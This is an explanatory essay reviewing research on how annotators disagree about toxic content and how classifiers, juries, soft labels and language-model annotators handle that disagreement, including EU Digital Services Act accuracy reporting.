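In the survey by Sap and colleagues, racist beliefs closely tracked ratings of anti-Black posts, so it is realistic to suppose that some annotators will rate a racist post as harmless because they agree with it. If three out of ten annotators do so and the rest label the post toxic, a strong perspectivist, who keeps every label, gives it a soft label of 0.7. A joke that three out of ten annotators recognise as harmless banter also gets 0.7, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the two alike. The perspectivist could exclude the three annotators who agree with the racist post, but they are attentive and consistent, so the only ground for excluding them is that their view is a bad one. Many people would readily say so, but that is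 a moral judgement, and keeping all the labels was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

Written rules and giving priority to Black annotators both handle this case well. The single scale gives the right result, but for a questionable reason. If this annotator is strict about everything except racism, the researchers may remove them because their ratings fit the model badly, even though the annotator did what the task asked.

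Outsiders often lack the knowledge to judge a slur used among friends, which is a good reason to ask members of the community. Chance and colleagues did so, and found that all the annotators of a slur agreed on whether its use was reclaimed for only 11% to 13% of posts. Unanimity among six to nine people is a demanding test, but these annotators' agreement was also low when measured by alpha.

A rule could allow members of a group to use the word among themselves, but annotators would then need to know who was speaking to whom, and they usually don't. A rule without the exception would be easy to apply consistently, but would lead moderators to delete friendly conversations. Strong perspectivism works best here, at least as a description, because the community is divided and the dataset would show it. But a moderator looking at a soft label of 0.5 still has to decide whether to delete the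 comment.

The devout annotator's label on the mildly profane comment meets every condition in the argument for minority labels. The annotator reports a real reaction, understands the sentence, and holds a view that others share, since religious participants were among the strictest in the large American survey. Yet few people would want a general news site to remove the comment. A church forum might want to remove it, and the label would be useful evidence there.

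On a single scale, the annotator's dissent has no effect once the model accounts for how strict they are. Suppose the comment has an intensity of −1, a typical annotator has a threshold of 1, and the devout annotator has a threshold of −2. The typical annotator would call the comment toxic 12% of the time and the devout one 73% of the time. The model attributes the whole difference to the annotators, so the comment's score stays at −1 whoever labels it. A measurement of the comment should work this way, but it also means that half of a site's users could be devout without changing any comment's score.

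Aroyo and Welty's quality check could put this annotator at an even greater disadvantage. It compares each annotator's answer with everyone else's combined answers using the cosine, a similarity measure that here runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Suppose two of fifteen annotators call the comment toxic. The other fourteen split thirteen to one against each of these two, so the similarity is 1 ÷ √(13² + 1²), or 0.08. For each annotator in the majority, the others split twelve to two in their favour, so the similarity is 12 ÷ √(12² + 2²), or 0.99.

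An annotator who often scores as low as 0.08 is marked as low quality unless they generally agree with some other annotator. A lone devout annotator or a lone expert on extremist codes would therefore be discarded, but two devout annotators could be kept because they agree with each other, as could several annotators with racist beliefs. Aroyo and Welty designed the check to catch spammers in medical work, where it was over 90% effective, and somebody who agrees with nobody is more likely to be a spammer than a misunderstood expert. But the check treats a rare opinion as a sign of error, an assumption perspectivists are supposed to reject. Asking annotators to label some comments twice, as the 2024 paper by Fleisig and colleagues suggests, would be fairer to people with unusual but consistent views.

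### Why equal weight does not help

Giving everyone's label the same weight avoids choosing between these annotators in a dataset, which can store any number of labels, but not in a moderation decision. The comment must either stay or go, so the moderator ends up counting votes, and the minority is still overruled.

Lowering the bar for removal protects minorities who are hurt by what others say, at the expense of minorities whose own way of speaking offends others. Suppose a site removes a comment when at least 20% of annotators call it toxic, instead of 50%. If Black annotators make up 20% of the pool and all object to a racist post, it is removed even if nobody else minds. But if devout annotators make up 20%, they can have "damn" removed in the same way. A comment now stays up only if more than 80% of annotators find it harmless. For Black users who use a reclaimed slur, the lower bar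 may remove both racist posts that hurt them and their own posts.

Under written rules, all dissent counts equally in the sense that none of it affects the label, but whoever writes the rules then has all the influence. Giving priority to a targeted group openly abandons equality. Placing all annotators on a single scale preserves it only by discounting how strict each one is. Anyone who wants a racist annotator's leniency to count for less than a Black annotator's objection has to argue for that on moral grounds.

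In the 2024 paper, Fleisig and colleagues recommend making such choices openly. They describe a range from "democratic" labelling, where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven" labelling, which seeks only some people's views. Expertise can come from lived experience. Their examples are medical questions, which it would be unreasonable to put to people without medical training, and community norms, where all members' views matter. Toxicity is awkward because it raises both kinds of question, such as whether a phrase is an extremist code, which takes specific knowledge to judge, and whether a forum should tolerate swearing, which is for its members to decide.

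### What "accuracy" means in the Digital Services Act

In the European Union, the choice of standard also has legal consequences. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. Under Article 15, platforms that moderate content automatically must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their systems. They must do this at least once a year, or every six months if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

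*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) points out that the Act doesn't define accuracy or specify what platforms should measure it against. The European Commission's draft reporting template at the time asked for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate" without further guidance.

Accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it can make a poor system look good. Wei and colleagues built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten words, and tested it on 1.7 million comments from Civil Comments. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments, and 42% of the comments it removed were not toxic. Because about 5.9% of the comments were toxic, a filter that removed nothing would have had an accuracy of about 94.1%.

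Wei and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should report precision and recall, which they connect to rights that EU law protects. Wrongly removing a comment lowers precision and interferes with its author's freedom of expression, while missing a toxic one lowers recall and may leave discriminatory content online. Reporting both would show whose interests a platform favours, which can't be seen from a single accuracy figure.

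Precision and recall still depend on who decides which comments deserve removal. The Act covers illegal content and content that breaks the platform's own terms. Rules define both, so a user's dislike of a rule does not show an error in the system. This is reasonable for laws, which citizens can change through elections, but less satisfactory for a company's terms, because the company can make its system more accurate by changing them. If the terms banned only the ten words in the filter above, the filter's precision and recall would both rise to 100%, even though it would remove the same comments as before.

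If a platform measured its system against toxicity labels, the result would depend on how it combined different annotators' labels. Wei and colleagues count 5.9% of Civil Comments as toxic, while Borkan and colleagues count 8%, possibly because they treat tied votes differently. The result would also depend on whether the platform used the majority label or individual people's settled judgements. Gordon and colleagues estimate that a system that predicted the majority label perfectly would still miss about half of individuals' settled "toxic" judgements.

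The people who check the system's decisions also disagree with each other. Reddit's moderators disagree on one case in seven. If moderators everywhere did, a program that copied one moderator's decisions exactly would appear to be wrong about 14% of the time when a second moderator checked it. All of that measured error would be disagreement between the two moderators.

A platform could measure this by having several people check each sampled comment, but it would be expensive. Wei and colleagues calculate that if one comment in a thousand left online is a violation, a platform would need to check about 96,000 random comments to estimate the share of violations to within 20% of its true value. In their simulations, sampling more cleverly cut this work by up to half. Getting a second opinion on every comment would double the work, although a platform could save money by getting second opinions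 on only some of them.

Their own study of Reddit shows how hard it is to compare the resulting figures. They estimated what share of personal attacks had been removed in six communities, and got at most 10% for r/politics and at most 84% for r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers had to assume that every removed comment was an attack. Moderators of r/legaladvice also remove many off-topic comments, which inflates its figure. The data didn't show which removals were automatic, although the Act asks only about automated systems.

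A regulator could make sense of such numbers only if the platform published the rule it applied, who judged the sample and how often those judges disagreed. A precision of 80% is a serious fault if trained reviewers nearly always agree on how the rule applies, but if they agree only 80% of the time, the rule may need more work than the classifier.

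## Training and testing classifiers on more than the majority label

Majority voting discards some annotators' labels far more often than others'. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) compared each annotator's labels for hate speech, positive sentiment or one of six emotions with the majority labels on the same texts. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators also agreed very little with the majority.

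Some of these low values must be due to chance, because the sentiment annotators gave only about 40 labels each, and disgust is so rare that a few odd choices can lower someone's kappa a lot. Still, a classifier trained on the majority labels would learn almost nothing about how these people judge.

The researchers also examined whose labels were discarded by majority vote in the sentiment data. The average kappa with the majority was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, while differences by gender and politics were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group, so a randomly chosen white annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator only about 55% of the time. The gap's statistical significance is also doubtful, because the published test implies about 2,390 people, more than the dataset contains.

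In *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, Balayn (2018) analysed 159,686 Wikipedia comments with ten toxicity labels each. After she removed 50 likely spammers, only 0.09% of the annotators agreed with the majority on every comment. The figure could be this low even if annotators rarely disagreed with the majority, because they labelled about 370 comments each. Someone who agreed with the majority 98% of the time would have only about a 0.06% chance of doing so on all 370.

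Her accuracy figures are more useful. On a sample with extra disputed comments, a simple classifier trained on majority labels matched 76% of majority labels but only 70% of individual annotators' labels. Training on the individual labels raised the 70% to only 71%, because the classifier still gave one answer per comment and so could not match every annotator when they disagreed.

### Majority labels in a study of Arabic sexism

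Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they split two to one on 34% of the comments. Carelessness explains little of this disagreement, since annotators who saw a comment again in a later batch gave the same answer 93% of the time.

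The researchers trained two Arabic language models on the majority labels and also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Depending on the model and dialect, these classifiers got 30% to 45% of the disputed comments wrong, compared with 9% to 23% of the unanimous ones. But one of the three annotators disagrees with the majority label on every disputed comment, so a randomly chosen annotator would have an error rate of 33% by the same measure.

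The majority labels also hid the kinds of mistakes the classifiers made. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra had an average F1 of 0.799 across the two classes, and the better Arabic model had 0.771. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modest dress that no annotator had considered sexist. The Arabic models more often missed sexism without insults, such as a remark that a wife's duty is obedience. Users would notice this difference in mistakes much more than the 0.028 difference in F1.

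The study is unusually helpful because it compares majority labels, soft labels and individual labels on the same comments, although sexism is narrower than toxicity and three people can't represent a whole country's speakers.

### Soft labels

Soft labels require the smallest change to ordinary training. The developer needs only the share of annotators who chose each label. The classifier keeps its usual design, but the loss changes. The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the classifier to make the average loss as small as possible.

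The usual loss is cross-entropy. For each possible label, it multiplies the share of annotators who chose it by the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave it, adds the results and reverses the sign. If seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack and the classifier gives "attack" a probability *p*, then

loss = −0.7 ln(*p*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The majority label for the same comment puts all the weight on "attack", so the loss is just −ln(*p*).

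| Predicted probability of "attack" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Training on the majority label pushes the classifier towards certainty, because the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. If the classifier is instead trained on the soft label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the prediction is also 0.7, and it is higher at 0.99 than at 0.5.

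In the 2017 Wikipedia study, Wulczyn and colleagues trained four classifier designs on majority labels and on soft labels. Soft labels raised the best classifier's AUC from 95.90 to 96.59 (out of 100), which means it got better at ranking comments that the majority called attacks above those it didn't. Its rank correlation with the share of annotators who saw an attack rose much more, from 58.77 to 68.17, close to the correlation of 71 between two random groups of ten annotators.

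The gain in correlation is solid, since all four designs improved by 7 to 12 points. The gain in AUC is less certain. A simpler design trained on majority labels had already reached 96.18, and soft labels added only 0.06 to it. The researchers also compared the classifiers on the same comments they had used to tune them.

Soft labels help a classifier predict the majority label, probably because a six-to-four vote could easily have gone the other way with ten other annotators. Training on the majority label teaches the classifier to treat such a close result as certain, while training on a soft label teaches it to favour the majority label only slightly.

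Soft labels helped less in the Arabic study. The average F1 barely changed. The predicted shares moved closer to the annotators' on disputed comments but usually further away on unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga point out that this would happen if the classifier made less extreme predictions about everything. A moderator would then see more scores near 0.5 without learning which comments people disagree about.

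### One output per annotator

To keep a record of who disagreed, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a classifier to predict every annotator's label separately. It works in four steps:

1. A language model shared by all annotators turns the post into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A small separate layer for each annotator turns those numbers into that person's predicted label.
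3. During training, the loss counts only the annotators who really labelled the post. Each label adjusts its annotator's own layer and the shared model.
4. For a new post, every layer makes a prediction, and the developer can count the votes or combine them in some other way.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network popular with the far right. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with about three annotators per post. The new classifier predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for one trained on majority labels. It took 22 minutes to train, about two minutes longer than the majority-label classifier. Eighteen separate classifiers took 158 minutes and scored lower (53.5), because each learned from only one person's labels.

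F1 rose only slightly, but the classifier's behaviour changed more. For every 100 hateful posts, the majority-trained classifier found about 69 and raised about 70 false alarms, while the new one found 60 and raised about 42 false alarms. A site that worries most about missed hate speech might well prefer the old classifier.

The variance of the separate predictions also gives a measure of expected disagreement. If a share *s* of the 18 layers predicts "hateful", the variance is *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.25 for an even split. The variance averaged 0.049 (roughly a 17 to 1 vote) when the classifier matched the majority label and 0.170 (roughly 14 to 4) when it didn't. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest sending posts with a high variance to human moderators.

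The variance tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty did. But a classifier trained to predict only the amount of disagreement did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who just wants to find disputed posts may therefore not need a layer for each annotator.

Disputed comments were harder to identify in the Arabic study. No classifier ranked a disputed comment above a unanimous one more than 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and separate layers were no more reliable at this than soft labels. This may be partly because the researchers had added many comments likely to be sexist. On Gab, most posts were probably harmless and easy to recognise as such, which makes disagreement easier to predict.

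Separate layers can make predictions worse where people disagree. When the Arabic classifiers learned each dialect on its own, the layers moved the predicted shares further from the annotators' shares on disputed Saudi and Egyptian comments. Separate layers also did slightly worse on disputed posts in the HateXplain experiment.

### Annotator profiles

A separate layer for each annotator is practical with 18 people but wasteful with thousands, most of whom labelled only a few comments. A developer can instead represent each annotator with an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that the classifier learns during training. The classifier takes a comment and an annotator's embedding and predicts that person's label. Annotators who judge alike can end up with similar embeddings, so each person's labels help predict the others'.

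If the profile also includes traits such as age or religion, a classifier can predict the judgements of somebody who has not labelled anything. These predictions will be weak, because demographic traits explain little of the disagreement about toxicity. In Balayn's experiment, adding age, gender and education did not improve overall accuracy on individual labels, although it did improve accuracy for annotators who often disagreed with the majority.

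A large language model can be given an annotator's profile in ordinary words. Chen and colleagues gave models up to 50 of an annotator's earlier answers, a written summary of the person's habits, or both, and asked them to answer as that person would. This worked poorly and unpredictably, and training a separate version of the model on each annotator's answers worked better. Their tasks concerned the meaning of sentences, and each of the four annotators had answered hundreds of questions, far more than most toxicity datasets offer.

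### Too few labels per person

Someone who labels 20 comments and calls 15% of them toxic gives a classifier three toxic examples. These may be enough to tell that the person is fairly lenient, but not whether they mind insults to religion more than insults to immigrants.

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, showed a limit of predicting individual annotators' labels. They gave a classifier each post and an annotator's identity, and counted how often it confidently predicted different labels for different people. In data from the Measuring Hate Speech project, where annotators had fewer than 20 labels each on average, the classifier learned just one label for more than 75% of the disputed posts and several labels for only about 12%.

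It did better on two datasets with averages of 64 and 479 labels per person, but even there it learned a single label for more than half of the disputed posts. The number of labels per person may not be the only reason for the difference, because the Measuring Hate Speech data had three possible labels and the other datasets had two.

More encouragingly, Anand and colleagues also report that on posts where a majority-trained classifier was unsure of the majority label, the individual classifier was more confident about the minority's labels than the majority's. They conclude that the individual classifier recovers information lost in majority voting. But with two possible labels, a classifier that gives the majority label a low probability must give the minority label a high one. The researchers had therefore selected posts whose wording already suggested the minority's label, and any second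 classifier would probably favour that label too.

Labels that annotators rarely use cause the same problem as having few labels per annotator. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues repeated their experiment with six emotions and 82 annotators, some of whom had never used a particular emotion label in the training data. Models with a separate layer for each annotator did worse than models trained on majority labels for four of the six emotions. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels each, separate layers did better for four of the six, but the differences were mostly within the variation between training runs.

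### Choosing a jury

Once a classifier can predict individual labels, somebody has to decide whose predictions count. In ordinary training, whoever happened to sign up for the labelling job decides this by accident. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make it a deliberate choice. A site's developer or moderator specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system does the rest:

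1. It draws annotators at random from the dataset to fill the seats.
2. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment.
3. It combines the ratings into one verdict, by majority vote or by averaging.
4. It repeats this with many other juries of the same make-up and reports the verdict of the median jury.

The system also reports how many of the juries agreed. In one sample output, 8 of the 12 jurors vote "toxic", and so do 85% of all the juries drawn. The user can look up each juror's traits and past labels, or ask for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

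The make-up of a jury can affect its verdict. Suppose a jury of five annotators decides by majority vote whether a joke about a saint is toxic, and 80% of religious annotators and 30% of other annotators would call it toxic.

| Religious jurors | Other jurors | Juries that say "toxic" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30% | Not toxic |
| 2 | 3 | 49% | Not toxic |
| 3 | 2 | 72% | Toxic |

Each person's opinion of the joke is the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on who is on the jury. In the middle row, barely more than half of the juries reach "not toxic", which is why the share of juries is worth reporting along with the verdict.

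Gordon and colleagues trained their system on the survey by Kumar and colleagues and asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The proportion of non-white jurors was 2.9 times that among the survey's respondents, and the proportion of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. Their juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

On the survey's scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same score for everybody. The system also predicted a comment's average rating better (an error of 0.27 against 0.41), so modelling individuals can help even a developer who only wants the average.

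These results are less impressive for three reasons. First, much of the improvement for individuals may come from learning which annotators are strict or lenient. The researchers mention earlier work in which adding a fixed correction for each annotator made predictions far more accurate. Second, most participants labelled only about 20 comments, around the number at which the classifier in the other study failed to learn individual views. Third, non-binary people made up about 1% of the survey, or roughly 170 people, so there was very little data behind the seats that moderators increased most.

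Drawing many juries protects the verdict against the system's mistakes about a few jurors but, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, much less well against a mistake that affects most of them. If the system wrongly predicts that nearly all religious annotators would object to a joke, nearly every jury with enough religious members will reach the same wrong verdict.

The 14% figure is also hard to generalise to an ordinary website because the survey overrepresented disputed comments, on which a change of jurors matters most. Using a different kind of classifier may also have changed some verdicts, regardless of who was on the jury.

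### Scoring without a single right answer

A test against majority labels can't show whether any of these methods works as intended. It gives no credit for predicting that 40% of people will object, and it counts a correct prediction of a dissenter's label as a mistake. The choice of test can also change which classifier ranks highest. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 competition on sexist tweets in which the team that came first by majority labels ranked 14th to 16th when judged against the share of annotators who chose each label.

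One way to test a classifier is to compare the shares it predicts with the shares observed. The *Manhattan distance* adds up the differences for all labels. If annotators split 70–30 and the classifier predicts 90–10, the distance is

|0.7 − 0.9| + |0.3 − 0.1| = 0.4

For two labels it runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (complete certainty about the wrong label).

The Manhattan distance is unsuitable for graded ratings because it ignores how far apart the grades are. If every annotator finds a comment "slightly toxic", the distance is 2 whether the classifier predicts "moderately toxic" or "extremely toxic" for all of them. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the *Wasserstein distance* as the minimum cost of turning one distribution into the other. This distance is 1 if the prediction is one grade too high for everyone and 3 if it is three grades too high, so the milder mistake gets the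 better score.

Neither distance shows whether the classifier is right about particular people. If Ann calls a comment toxic and Ben doesn't, a classifier that predicts the reverse gets the shares exactly right but both people wrong. The *error rate per annotator*, which compares each predicted label with the same person's real one, would be 100% in this case.

The Learning With Disagreements competition used all three measures in 2025. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, explain that earlier rounds had used cross-entropy, which later research found to behave counterintuitively. One drawback is that the average cross-entropy depends on how much the annotators disagreed as well as on how good the classifier is. In the table of losses above, a perfect prediction scores 0.61 on the comment that split the annotators seven to three, but 0 on a unanimous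 comment.

But the Manhattan distance has its own flaw when few annotators label each comment. Suppose 10% of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, and three of them label it. Usually all three say "not toxic". A classifier that predicts the true 10% gets an average distance of 0.29, while one that predicts 0% gets 0.20. Since a lower distance counts as better, a classifier scores better by ignoring the minority. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because its average is lowest when the classifier predicts the true share.

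In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) treat the classifier as one more annotator so that they don't have to choose a correct answer. They had two people label each of more than 180,000 comments in English, Italian and Slovenian, and trained classifiers on both labels. On new comments, the classifiers agreed with the annotators at an alpha of 0.57 to 0.60, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.59 to 0.60.

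Disagreement between annotators limits how well a classifier can perform, but a classifier can still agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of annotators would call a comment hateful, two annotators picked at random agree only 68% of the time, whereas a classifier that chooses the majority label agrees with 80% of them. A classifier whose alpha with the annotators equals their alpha with each other may therefore still have room for improvement.

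### Results of the competitions

The 2025 competition had two tasks, predicting the share of annotators who chose each label and predicting each annotator's label. Fifteen teams took part. The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. None covered toxicity, so the results show how well the methods work in general but not how well they would work for moderation.

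Two teams, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa, used large language models to predict each annotator's answers, then added up the predictions to get the share of annotators giving each answer. DeMeVa gave its model ten of each person's earlier answers, and Opt-ICL gave as many as would fit. PromotionGo entered only the task of predicting shares for irony and came first, using a smaller language model with extra, artificially varied training examples. So modelling individuals was not necessary to predict how a group would split.

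Another team, McMaster, found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most, though demographic groups had added nothing measurable in the toxicity experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues. The irony data came in nine languages, so nationality may have helped partly by indicating which language or variety an annotator spoke. A further team found that averaging several answers from a model, or combining them by vote, reliably helped, but picking the single best answer, which works well in mathematics, did not.

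The previous round, in 2023, was closer to toxicity, with datasets on hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. Even so, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) concludes that more thought is needed on how useful it is to model individual annotators and how best to score such tasks.

The Arabic study from November 2026 gives a partial answer. The table shows the average results of the two Arabic models on the combined test set. Because there are only two labels, half the Manhattan distance equals the gap between the predicted and the actual share of annotators who found a comment sexist.

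| Training labels | Average F1 | Manhattan distance | Gap in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.765 | 0.496 | 25 points |
| Soft | 0.774 | 0.462 | 23 points |
| One output per annotator | 0.774 | 0.447 | 22 points |

Keeping the disagreement did no harm here, but it didn't help much. Most of the individual comparisons behind these averages were too uncertain to establish a difference. Always predicting the same typical share would give a gap of 37 points, so the classifiers had learned a good deal about the comments, most of it from majority labels alone.

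GPT-5.6 Terra came closer, with a gap of 20 points, when the researchers asked it how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist. They also had it imitate each annotator from eight examples. Compared with giving the same answer for everyone, this reduced its errors about individual annotators on the Saudi and Egyptian comments but raised its error rate on the Moroccan ones from 20.6% to 23.7%. The Moroccan annotators differed most in how often they called comments sexist, so individual predictions should have helped most there.

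### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a classifier correctly predicts that 40% of a site's users would find the joke about the saint toxic, which is the share if a fifth of the users are religious. The moderator still has to decide whether to remove the joke or leave it up.

A majority threshold leaves it up, which disappoints 40 users in every hundred. The threshold needn't be 50%, though. That figure treats wrongly removing a comment and wrongly leaving it up as equally bad. In general, removal does less harm when

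share who object × harm of leaving it up > share who don't × harm of removing it

If leaving a comment up does four times as much harm to someone who objects as removing it does to someone who doesn't, the threshold falls to 20%, and the joke is removed. The classifier can predict what share of people object, but not the ratio of harms. A threshold also needs fairly exact predictions. In the Arabic study, predictions typically missed the annotators' share by over 20 percentage points, so a predicted 40% could easily be 20% or 60%. But those shares came from only three annotators, so they are very coarse themselves.

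A jury with three religious members out of five removes the joke, against the wishes of 60% of users. That could be right for a forum attached to a church, or for comments about people's faith. A jury has the advantage that users can see who was on it and argue about the choice, but whoever picks the jurors can also pick the result by trying different juries until one gives the preferred verdict.

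If each user sets their own filter, a comment doesn't need one verdict for everyone. With perfect predictions, the 40 users who object never see the joke and the other 60 do. Real filters make mistakes. If the filter is wrong about a quarter of each group, 10 users see a joke they object to and 15 miss one they would have accepted. It is then wrong about 25 people, compared with 40 if everyone sees the joke. But if only 10 users in a hundred mind a comment, leaving it up for everyone is wrong for 10, and the same filter is still wrong about 25. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a personal filter is better than a common rule only when it is wrong about fewer people. Personal filters are therefore most useful on disputed comments, but classifiers also predict worst on those comments.

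Balayn argues for such filters on principle. Each user would install one and choose its settings, and the site would hide comments instead of deleting them, so commenters would keep their freedom of expression. She also suggests a reminder that the filter is on, so that users remember they are missing some comments. These ideas are reasonable, but she did not ask users whether they wanted them.

There is little direct evidence that users want to adjust a filter. The survey by Kumar and colleagues shows only that people differ in which comments they want to see, and personal thresholds brought little improvement there. The YouTube creators in the *Promptimizer* field study did write filters for their own accounts. But creators are responsible for the comments under their videos, so they have much more reason to put in the work than someone who reads a news site for ten minutes a day.

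If most readers never change the settings, the filter's default determines what they see. The site has to choose that default, either by using a threshold or by asking a particular group of people.

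## Language models as annotators, and as products of toxicity labels

Researchers and developers increasingly get toxicity labels from large language models instead of paid annotators. They give the model a definition of toxicity and a comment, ask whether the comment is toxic, and record the answer. Toxicity labels have also shaped some of these models, because developers used Perspective's scores to choose training text and to evaluate the models' output.

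### Agreement between models

A model can match human labels fairly often and still apply a different standard. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini relabelled 7,838 human-labelled texts and agreed with the human label on 86.4% of them. It changed 748 labels from not hateful to hateful, and only 270 from hateful to not hateful. The published figures imply that it changed about 18% of the human "not hateful" labels and about 7% of the "hateful" ones. Replacing the human labels with the model's would therefore increase the number of texts labelled hateful.

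Models also disagree with each other. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models judge chatbot responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a dataset with safety labels. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both models came from the same family.

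People probably disagree more than this, but there is little evidence for it. Oesterling and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the claim that models disagree less than people on safety tasks. Only one of them, by Movva and colleagues (2024), compares judgements of safety in conversations. The other, by Bojić and colleagues (2025), is about sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. Raw rates of conflict are also hard to compare between tasks, because they depend partly on how often the annotators label something "unsafe".

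*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also describes models as agreeing more than people do, and warns that using them to label hate speech can hide informative disagreement. The extra agreement is an improvement to the extent that models make fewer careless mistakes than tired crowd workers, but it can also come from losing settled differences of opinion.

Suppose 60% of a site's users would always call a comment toxic and 40% never would. Ten randomly chosen users would split six to four on average. If ten runs of a model that always flags the comment replace those users, all ten votes are for toxic. The soft label rises from 0.6 to 1, and the dataset looks more reliable although it describes the users less accurately.

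### Repeating the question and rewording it

Having people label the same items again helps to separate their slips from their opinions, but a model's consistency is harder to interpret. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. Each model labelled the tweets three times under each of 12 designs. The designs used the same definitions but differed in whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence.

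| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model, same design, another run | 0.91 |
| Same model, different design | 0.76 |
| Model and human majority | 0.54 |

A model that repeats its answer under one design may change it under another, equally reasonable design. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. The same change raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction works for all models.

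The choice of model mattered even more. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o mini labelled 39.8%. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

A researcher who estimated the share of offensive tweets from this sample would normally report a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, which accounts only for chance in which tweets were drawn. Reiter and colleagues calculate that also accounting for the choice of design and model increases the margin to 12.8 points for offensive tweets and 17.7 points for hate speech.

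Task design also affects human annotators. When they labelled the same tweets under five versions of the task, the share they flagged had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with nearly 6 for the models.

### Does a model's uncertainty match human disagreement?

Losing the dissenting labels would matter less if a model could predict when people would disagree. The simplest approach is to ask the model to state its confidence in each label. But Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence matched how often a model repeated its own answer better than it matched how often the model agreed with people. Confidence in labels for offensive language also fell by 6.6 percentage points when the same tweets appeared in groups of six. So a stated confidence of 95% is a poor guide to whether 95% of people would agree with the label.

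A better approach is to ask the model what share of annotators would choose each label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared this with running a model ten times and counting its answers, using data on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. On texts where at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority, asking for the share gave the better prediction in 98% of comparisons.

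They also compared ordinary chat models with "reasoning" models from the DeepSeek-R1 series of early 2025, whose training rewards answers that a program can check. The reasoning models did better in only 18% of comparisons on the disputed texts. They suggest that training on problems with a single right answer leaves these models poorly suited to questions with several. By contrast, asking a chat model to reason step by step improved its predictions in 70% of comparisons.

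The paper's abstract says that this kind of reasoning training harms predictions of disagreement, but the results are more mixed. On a random sample of texts, the reasoning models' predicted shares were closer to the real ones in 62% of comparisons. This may be because people agree about most texts, so a confident prediction is usually close, though the disputed texts matter more to a moderator.

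Training a language model on annotators' votes helps its confidence reflect how much they disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used tweets that five people had each labelled as offensive or not. The table shows the average gap between the share of annotators who found a tweet offensive and the probability implied by the model's answer and confidence.

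| Training | Qwen 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 points | 32 points |
| Majority labels only | 20 points | 24 points |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 17 points | 19 points |
| Full method, which also rewards matching the vote | 16 points | 17 points |

With five annotators, each vote is worth 20 points, so the full method's average error is less than one vote. But that average combines two kinds of error, choosing the wrong majority label and misjudging how close the vote was. A smaller average error therefore doesn't prove that the model has become better at identifying disputed tweets.

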